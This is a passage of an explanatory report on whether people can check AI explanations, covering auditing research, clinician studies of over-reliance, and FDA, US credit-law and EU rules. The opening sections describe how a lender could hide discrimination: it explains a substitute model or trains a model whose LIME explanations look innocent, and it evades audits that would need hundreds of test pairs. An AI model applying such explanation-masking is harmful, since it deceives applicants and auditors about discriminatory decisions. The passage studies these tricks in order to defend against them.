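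A suitable second model always exists. Every possible yes-or-no model that uses only permitted information has an opposite that reverses all its decisions. Exactly one of the two will refuse this applicant, so half of all such models do. Le Merrer and Trédan also show how a bank could build a plausible one from a decision tree, a model that reaches a decision through a series of questions, by removing the questions about age.

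The deception can be detected only by comparing cases. If two applicants have identical permitted information but get different decisions, the permitted information can't be the whole reason. To estimate how hard such pairs are to find, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on 1,000 German credit records. They treated four attributes as forbidden information: employment, age, foreign nationality, and sex and marital status combined. Swapping all four between real profiles changed 4.25% of the decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

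By their estimate, an investigator would need to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second, and find no such pair, to be 99% confident that the model didn't discriminate. The usual formula gives somewhat lower numbers. The chance of missing the problem *n* times in a row is (1 − 0.0425)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 107 pairs, and the same calculation for sex and marital status gives about 1,700. Either way, one applicant can't run that many tests, and a bank could block anyone who tried.

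### Pooling many explanations

Applicants could instead pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with the region in which it is supposed to hold, such as "we refuse applicants whose income is between €20,000 and €22,000 and who have two other loans". If others in that region got loans, the rule is wrong there. The error of one explanation is

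error = P(the rule and the model disagree, given that the applicant is in the region)

To estimate it, an auditor needs other people in the same region. If the region covers one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 applicants will contain about one person from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region.

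These regions can be tiny when a model has many inputs. In an artificial example with *d* inputs, the researchers prove that, at certain points, any explanation that gives each input a fixed weight either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region that covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 inputs, such a region covers less than one person in a billion.

Auditing may be easier on real data than in this example, and the researchers expect that auditors can check some rule-based explanations of models with few inputs. Their results don't cover SHAP scores, which have no clear region. An explanation that passes the audit could still mislead in other ways. The researchers conclude that for complex models, auditors need more access to the model itself.

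### Proving that the bank followed the procedure

Cryptography can check part of the bank's work without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's internal numbers without disclosing them. For each application, the bank then returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without exposing the private numbers in it. If the bank switched to a different model after publishing the commitment, the proofs would fail.

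The explanations come from LIME, a common method. It invents several hundred applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on each, fits a simple weighted formula to the outputs, and reports the inputs with the largest weights. A dishonest bank could choose invented applicants that produce a harmless-looking explanation. To prevent this, the bank and the real applicant each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine which applicants are invented.

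With standard LIME and small neural networks, producing a proof took up to 1.5 minutes and verifying it took at most 0.12 seconds. The networks had two layers of 16 units and were far smaller than a language model, so the method is more relevant to simple credit models than to chatbots.

This would stop the trick in *The Bouncer Problem*, because the bank could no longer explain a different model from the one that made the decision. But the proof covers only the calculation. LIME is an approximation, so it can misrepresent the model even when it is calculated correctly. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions while LIME produces innocent explanations of them. Every proof would still be valid, so to rule this out the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model, which *ExpProof* doesn't attempt.

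## Do experts check, and do they decide better when they can?

Doctors who could check an AI's reason may still not do so, because checking takes time and most outputs of a good system are right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, mostly without noticing. On this view, over-reliance is avoidable, and it should fall when checking gets easier or mistakes become more serious.

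### What a check is worth

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words. As a formula, a check pays if

chance that the AI is wrong × share of its errors that the check catches × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and an error is as bad as losing 200 minutes of a doctor's time. A check that catches 60% of errors is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 minutes of the doctor's time per case, and one that catches 10% is worth 1 minute. A doctor can look up "lactate 4.1 at 06:40" in seconds, so that check is worth doing even if it catches few errors. If the explanation is only "laboratory values mattered most", the doctor could easily spend more than a minute searching the results and catch nothing.

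Six minutes doesn't go far with a longer text. At the pace of the clinicians who tested VeriFact, it is enough for two claims.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the same check also made the doctor reject 2% of correct outputs, and each rejection lost 100 minutes, the loss would be 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 minutes per case. The better check would still save about 4 minutes per case overall, but the weaker one would lose more time than it saved. The formula also assumes that catching an error saves all the time the error would have lost, although the doctor still has to find the right diagnosis.

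It also leaves out the fact that the doctor spends the time but the patient suffers most of the harm, so a doctor who thinks mainly about the queue will check too little. In an emergency, the delay itself can be harmful, and the US regulator treats urgent decisions differently. The 5% is also an average. Some outputs are much more doubtful than others, and a doctor who can tell which should spend the time on those.

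### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers think this is because a small maze takes about as much effort to solve as to check, so the route saves little work. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit for the same reason. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question can take as long as reading the passage.

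Other experiments varied how hard the explanation was to use, for instance by replacing the drawn route with written directions ("left, up, right, up"). Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

Errors are easier to spot in mazes than in medicine. Every wrong maze answer came with a visible mistake that people could recognise without training, whereas few of DeepRare's failed diagnoses came from a factual error or a misused source. The maze results show that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but doctors would probably catch fewer errors than those results suggest.

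### More looking, but not clearly better decisions

In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recorded where 56 medical students and doctors looked while they judged 24 chest X-rays for pleural effusion. Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and six of the recommendations were wrong. Half the participants could open an evidence card that listed where to look and what to look for, such as blunting of the costophrenic angle. The card had no heat map, confidence score or further diagnosis.

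The results for the six X-rays with wrong advice were:

| | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts of gaze between the AI's advice and the X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Accepted the advice without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, so people who could open the card looked more. But the extra time on the X-ray was less than a second, and Han and colleagues point out that more shifts of gaze may also reflect uncertainty.

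The evidence for better decisions is weak. Each group made 168 decisions about wrong recommendations, so the difference in the last row is only nine more rejections, which could easily be chance. Han and colleagues don't present it as an improvement in diagnosis. Even with the card, participants accepted more than four in ten wrong recommendations. The third row is hard to interpret because opening the card counted as a check, and only one group had a card to open.

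The group with the card also included more students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28 in the group without it), and this difference in experience may have hidden some of the card's benefit. Recommendations counted as right or wrong according to the labels in a public collection of X-rays, and no radiologist confirmed those labels for the experiment.

Han and colleagues also varied the stakes. Half the participants read that a mistake could delay treatment, and the others read that the X-ray was part of a routine review. The formula predicts more checking when an error would do more harm, but the text had no clear effect on where people looked. Participants may not have found the text convincing, since no real patient was at risk. The researchers didn't ask whether they felt any difference.

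### Checking only when the AI disagrees

Clinicians often say that they would look at an explanation only when something seemed wrong. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina who had tried a mock-up of software that predicts whether treatment will stop controlling the virus. One participant would open the explanation if the AI's risk estimate differed from their own impression, but said that if the two matched, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation."

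Two participants asked for better pointers, which would make checking easier. The mock-up numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, and one participant wanted the month and year. The other wanted to know when an entry about injection drug use had been recorded, because staff don't ask about such things at every visit. A third participant wanted to know how much each factor had contributed in order to act on it, for example by having a social worker look for housing.

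These are opinions about a mock-up with three hypothetical patients, and people may behave differently in a busy clinic. But neurosurgeons showed the same preference in an experiment. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to decide from MRI scans whether a brain tumour was a glioblastoma or a less aggressive glioma. For each of 25 patients, they answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map. The AI was right for 22 of the 25.

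Before each heat map appeared, the surgeons said whether they wanted to see it. Of the 35 surgeons, 23 wanted it in fewer than 30% of cases, including five who never wanted it. Three always wanted it. The surgeons were more likely to want it if the AI had disagreed with their first answer.

The study's tallies show what this habit would gain and what it would miss:

| Surgeon's first answer | Decisions | AI wrong |
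|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 615 | 39 (6%) |
| Disagreed with the AI | 144 | 50 (35%) |

If avoiding an error is worth 200 minutes and a check catches 60% of errors, a check is worth about 42 minutes when the surgeon and the AI disagree and about 8 minutes when they agree, so it makes sense to check disagreements first. But in 39 of the 89 decisions where the AI was wrong (44%), the surgeon had already made the same mistake, and checking only disagreements would have missed all of these.

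The share of missed errors would probably be lower in most diagnoses. This task had only two possible answers, so a surgeon and an AI that were both wrong had to agree. With dozens of possible diseases, they could give different wrong answers. Still, the same feature of a scan can mislead both a doctor and an AI, and their agreement then falsely reassures the doctor.

### What the heat maps added

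The surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

These averages combine two opposite effects. The tallies allow a separate calculation for right and wrong predictions, pooling the decisions of all the surgeons:

| Surgeons correct | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
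|---|---|---|
| Alone | 86.0% | 56.2% |
| With the prediction | 91.3% | 47.2% |
| With the heat map as well | 91.9% | 48.3% |

Surgeons were more accurate with the AI's prediction when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose because the prediction was right far more often. The heat map then changed only 13 of 759 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. In cases where the AI was wrong, the heat map led to a net gain of one correct answer.

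Jin and colleagues chose their heat-map method because, of the 16 methods they compared, it best reflected how the model reached its decisions. The surgeons objected that the map marked a location without identifying the finding there. One said "it's just confusing" after wondering whether a highlighted area was meant to be dead tissue in the centre of the tumour and noticing more dead tissue elsewhere that the map had not highlighted.

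How sensible a map looked was also an unreliable guide to whether the prediction was correct. In two of the paper's examples, surgeons rated how well the map matched their clinical judgement. The map for a wrong prediction scored 6.65 out of 10, and the map for a correct one scored 3.13. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the range, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

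The surgeons always saw the heat map last, after they had already answered twice, so they may have been reluctant to change their answers again. The AI was also wrong about only three patients, so the results for wrong predictions depend heavily on those three scans. Even so, this is one of the better studies available. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, lists it as one of eight studies (15.7% of the total) with a low risk of bias.

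### Marked regions and faster agreement

A box around an abnormality shows a doctor exactly where to look, which should make checking easy. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports an experiment in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested such boxes on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, accompanied by either a box around the important region or a similar image from a past case.

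| Physicians correct | Box | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly improved accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers found no evidence that the kind of explanation mattered, and physicians made the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time with either kind.

Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI faster, even when its advice was wrong. Some may have agreed quickly because they looked inside the box and found the abnormality. But the boxes must also have sped up some agreement with wrong advice that a careful look would have prevented. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, warned that physicians may rely too much on what the computer tells them.

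The boxes could still be the better choice overall. They added 7.5 percentage points when the AI was right and subtracted at most a few when it was wrong. Taking both figures at face value, boxes help on balance if the AI is right more than 25% of the time, as any system worth using would be. A hospital could reasonably prefer boxes, but it shouldn't expect them to protect patients from the AI's mistakes.

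The benefit also depended on the physician's specialty. When the AI was right, boxes helped physicians who weren't radiologists only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. Every physician got one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than no explanation.

### Step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for 20 real cases, based on a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4, given as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief argument about each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

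| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

For the list, the AI's accuracy and the last two columns count only the first diagnosis listed. The ranges cover explanations with and without errors. Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7 points.

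Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. The comparison with the list supports this, because radiologists followed the list's first diagnosis much more often when it was wrong. But radiologists who saw the reasoning still followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis with hardly any explanation. The reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis seems to have come from cases where the AI was right.

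Some of that advantage may come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations, because the instructions that produced the explanations also changed the diagnoses. In one case, a woman had a mass in an eye that had long been blind, as well as tumours in her liver and spine. The step-by-step version correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had started in the eye, while the list of five diagnoses didn't include melanoma.

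The step-by-step version was right in one more of the 20 cases than the bare diagnosis. Each case is worth 5 points, so better answers could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step version was right in three more cases than the first diagnosis on the list, which could account for all 9.7 points.

To separate the two effects, the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the other formats disappeared. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% with no AI. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help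 made a larger difference.

It is also unclear whether the radiologists checked the steps. They followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% when it didn't. If they had been relying on the reasoning, the errors should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. They may have used the suggested diagnosis as a prompt and then recognised the disease in the images, which would be a good way to use the AI but not a check of its explanation.

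The list only partly matched Miller's proposal that software should present evidence for and against several options, because it still recommended one option, labelled the "best fit" in the eye case, and gave arguments against the others. Its poor result therefore may not count against the proposal. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diseases may also make a list look complete, so doctors don't consider a sixth.

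### A heat map that exposed the fault

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians can reject a model's output when the explanation shows that the model is using the wrong evidence. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients who had suddenly developed serious breathing problems, along with test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

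Each clinician saw two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

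The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The predictions changed it as follows:

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (the researchers' figure, before rounding), which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The maps could have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they recovered any.

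These conditions were unusually favourable for spotting the model's fault, because the maps showed it and every clinician knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In this study they had to realise that the colours showed what the model relied on, recognise that those areas were irrelevant, and then discount the prediction. A written reason such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would have removed the first step, but the study didn't test written reasons.

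According to The Hospitalist, clinicians always assessed the two patients without AI help before the others. Any improvement with practice would have raised the later scores, so the biased model may have lowered scores slightly more than the figures show. The order doesn't affect the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps.

### Help when the AI is right, protection when it is wrong

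The five experiments on clinicians become easier to compare if the benefit of each explanation is split according to whether the AI was right. The table gives differences in percentage points, and a positive number means better decisions:

| Experiment | Comparison | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Evidence card or none | Not reported | +5.3 |
| RSNA | Box or similar past case | +7.5 | −2.5 |
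| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning or diagnosis only | +0.7 to +12.8 | +0.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Heat map added to prediction | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map or none | +1.5 | +2.3 |

For Spitzer and colleagues, the figures show how much more often radiologists followed right diagnoses and rejected wrong ones, and the last column covers only explanations with errors. For Jabbour and colleagues, "wrong" means the biased model.

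None of the differences in the last column demonstrates an improvement. They are small or uncertain, partly because the researchers included few wrong outputs. Jin and colleagues included three, Han and colleagues six, and Spitzer and colleagues four in the step-by-step version. Studies this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

Most of the explanations were also unlikely to protect clinicians from wrong output. The heat maps didn't name a finding, and the boxes accompanied a diagnosis that physicians were inclined to accept. The evidence card, which told people what to look for and where, had the largest positive figure. That would fit Fok and Weld's table of earlier studies, but a difference of nine decisions is too small to be conclusive. None of the five experiments included the most direct test, which would give two groups of clinicians the same wrong output, one with a broad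 reason and the other with a specific reason.

A rise in overall accuracy can't replace that test, because clinicians can become more accurate without checking anything, just by following a better AI more often. Jin and colleagues' surgeons reached 88.5% accuracy with all the help available, not significantly better than the AI's 88.0%. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the AI alone did better than every group of radiologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so its result can't show whether the explanations would have protected anyone from wrong advice.

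The AI in these experiments was also wrong fairly often, in 12% of cases for Jin and colleagues and 25% for Han and colleagues. As systems improve, each check becomes less worthwhile. If the error rate in the opening example fell from 5% to 1%, the check that was worth 6 minutes would be worth 1.2 minutes. By the formula, a doctor who needed 3 minutes to check would be right to stop checking, and the errors that checking would have caught would then reach patients.

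## What do the rules require people to be able to check?

Regulators can make developers and lenders give people something to check. In the United States, makers of some medical software can avoid regulation if doctors can review the reasons for its recommendations. US lenders must tell people why they refused them credit. The European Union (EU) gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. These rules differ in who can check and in which of the three checks (truth, support and faithfulness) they make possible.

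### Doctors' review in place of the regulator's

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. A product has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
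3. It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA doesn't regulate software as a device if it meets all four criteria. If it fails any of them, its maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In effect, the fourth criterion lets the doctor's review replace the regulator's. But that criterion concerns what the maker intends, not what doctors do, and in experiments, doctors often accept wrong advice.

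The agency explains how it reads the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it published on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways. It makes four recommendations, and one of its examples is software that lists treatment options for a patient whose kidneys have failed:

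| What the FDA recommends | What the kidney software does |
|---|---|
| State the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients; the decision must not be urgent | Serves doctors who have the time and training to understand the guidelines behind the options |
| Identify the information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be | Names its inputs, such as the diagnosis and test results, and sets quality requirements for them |
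| Describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm | Describes this and names the guidelines, which report the clinical studies behind them |
| Show relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | Shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and flags missing information |

The last row does the most to make the recommendation checkable. Suppose one option requires a potassium level below 5.5, and the software reports "potassium 5.1 on 3 March". A doctor can look up the result (the truth check) and read the guideline to see whether that level justifies the option (the support check). Because the software applies a written rule, the doctor can also apply the rule and see whether it leads to the same option. This is close to a faithfulness check, which a doctor couldn't do at the bedside for a large neural network.

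The FDA also gives examples of programs that fail, including one that suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its label describes its purpose, users and outputs. But it is a device because the doctor can't tell which information it takes from the patient's record, which variables most influenced its suggestions, or whether the developers tested it on data separate from the training data.

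Another program ranks treatments for depression by their results in published studies. It fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of those studies or identify which studies best match the patient. A doctor would need both to judge whether the studies support the ranking.

The guidance is less clear about what a machine-learning product has to show. The FDA lists AI among the methods a developer might describe but doesn't explain how a product that uses it could meet the criteria, so the law firm Covington overstates only slightly when it calls the guidance "silent on AI". For example, a list of importance scores would reveal the key variables that the mammogram program kept hidden. But if the list gave only names, such as "age, breast density, family history", it would lack the facts about the patient that the fourth recommendation asks for, and the developer would be taking a risk.

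### Urgent decisions, images and trends

The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It also argues that people under time pressure are more likely to over-rely on software, which it calls automation bias. It lists a sepsis alert as an example of a device, so an alert that cites "lactate 4.1 at 06:40" would also be a device, even though a doctor could confirm that result in seconds. The FDA's position is still defensible, because reviewing the basis of the alert also means considering other causes of a raised lactate.

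Covington points out that the FDA has never defined "time-critical", though the examples in its guidance give some idea of what it means. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart and circulation problems, but it would if the same program predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the evidence behind this policy. The only source the FDA cites for its concern about automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The five clinician experiments compared earlier would have been better evidence of over-reliance, but none tested whether it gets worse when time is short.

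Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, however good its explanation is. A program that reports a blunted left costophrenic angle and draws a box around it counts as a device, even though any radiologist can check the angle. But a program that works from a radiologist's written report of the same finding can qualify for the exemption.

The first criterion also excludes patterns, which the FDA defines as repeated or sequential measurements. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings therefore fails this criterion. Most of the intensive-care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted alerts to show trends, but following trends more closely makes a program less likely to escape regulation.

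Most of the imaging systems and sepsis alerts that researchers have tested would therefore be devices. The independent-review test doesn't apply to devices, and the guidance sets no standard for their explanations.

### Why "your score was too low" is not a reason

When a US lender refuses an application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to notify the applicant, usually within 30 days. The lender must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones for the refusal.

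Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a denial just by citing its internal standards or policies, or just by telling applicants that they failed to achieve a qualifying score. The second explanation is true of everyone the scoring system turns down, so it only restates the decision. Applicants can't find an error in it or learn from it what they would have to change.

But a "specific" reason doesn't have to be as detailed as "60 days late on the car loan in March". The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, or explaining how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The lender must still name factors that its system actually scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason.

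A reason without a figure or date leaves applicants little to check. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly fixes this. If the lender used a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. An applicant refused for "late payments" can then look up those payments in the report and may find that they belong to somebody else.

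The commentary doesn't prescribe one way to select the principal reasons, but it describes two acceptable methods. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60 points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
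|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Existing debts | 14 | 18 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| Payment record | 31 | 32 | 1 | 38 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 62 | | 71 | |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects length of residence and existing debts, and the second selects existing debts and payment record. Both lists describe the same calculation correctly, but neither shows the applicant what would have changed the decision. Length of residence is the first method's main reason, yet matching the average length of residence among applicants who narrowly passed would have raised this applicant's score only to 57 points.

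### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes Regulation B, addressed AI in two circulars. The first reminded lenders that they owe applicants an explanation even if an advanced algorithm made the decision (CU Times, 2022). In that circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau concluded that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a decision, and that not understanding their own model is no defence.

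The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), dealt with overly broad reasons. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and the bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest one if it didn't reflect the real reason. If a lender reduced someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought. If a model refused an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be adequate.

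The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the bureau considered guidance unlawful if it went beyond the statute or regulation, and thought even lawful guidance should return only if needed to reduce the compliance burden.

The withdrawal didn't change the duty, because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B. A lender that can't identify its principal reasons still can't comply. But an applicant who gets "purchasing history" as a reason can no longer cite a current official statement that this reason is too broad, and would have to argue the point from the regulation.

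In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes: removing the "effects test", narrowing the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricting credit programmes for particular groups. Cooley lists no change to the duty to give reasons.

Without the effects test, however, it matters more whether a lender's stated reasons are the real ones. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. NCLC, a consumer-law centre, objects that removing the test goes against 50 years of legal authority. A claim under Regulation B now depends more on what the lender used or intended, and *The Bouncer Problem* shows that one applicant can't discover this from a single explanation.

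### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under one ruling, a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The right would not normally apply when a doctor weighs an AI's suggestion and then makes the decision.

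The leading case on what the information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision.

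A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

To let CK verify this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. CK or an expert could then have looked for scores that didn't fit the stated rule. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the information has to be detailed enough for a faithfulness check, in which a person determines whether the decision was really based on that information.

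The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but it didn't adopt the expert's list. The company can't provide that explanation by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

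Suppose the applicant in the invented scorecard has debts of €9,000, which earn 14 points, and debts below €5,000 would earn 24. The lender could explain that the applicant would have reached the pass mark of 60 with debts below €5,000. The applicant can check the €9,000 against their bank statements, and can argue that a debt of that size is weak evidence of whether someone will pay €10 a month. But they can't confirm that lower debts would have changed the decision unless they can run the model.

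The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful, but CK gets little to verify it with. A data protection authority or court may be better able to check. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority with the formula and the data could recalculate the score and compare it with the explanation, although the ruling doesn't require it to. The ruling also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

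The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR. In August 2026, Kowalski reported in *AI Act* that the proposal was still before the European Parliament.

### The AI Act and its moving dates

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which are on a list in its Annex III, and many medical devices, which it covers through Annex I. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which gives these dates:

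| Provision | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 (transparency and human oversight) | Annex III, including credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 (right to an explanation) | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. A description of its ability to explain its output is required only "where applicable", so a developer can apparently comply without giving a reason for each output.

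Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. The article generally doesn't require them to check particular outputs. The exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities. The article doesn't require similar confirmation of a diagnosis or a credit score.

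Even these requirements may not fully apply to medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can limit how far Articles 13 and 14 apply in those cases.

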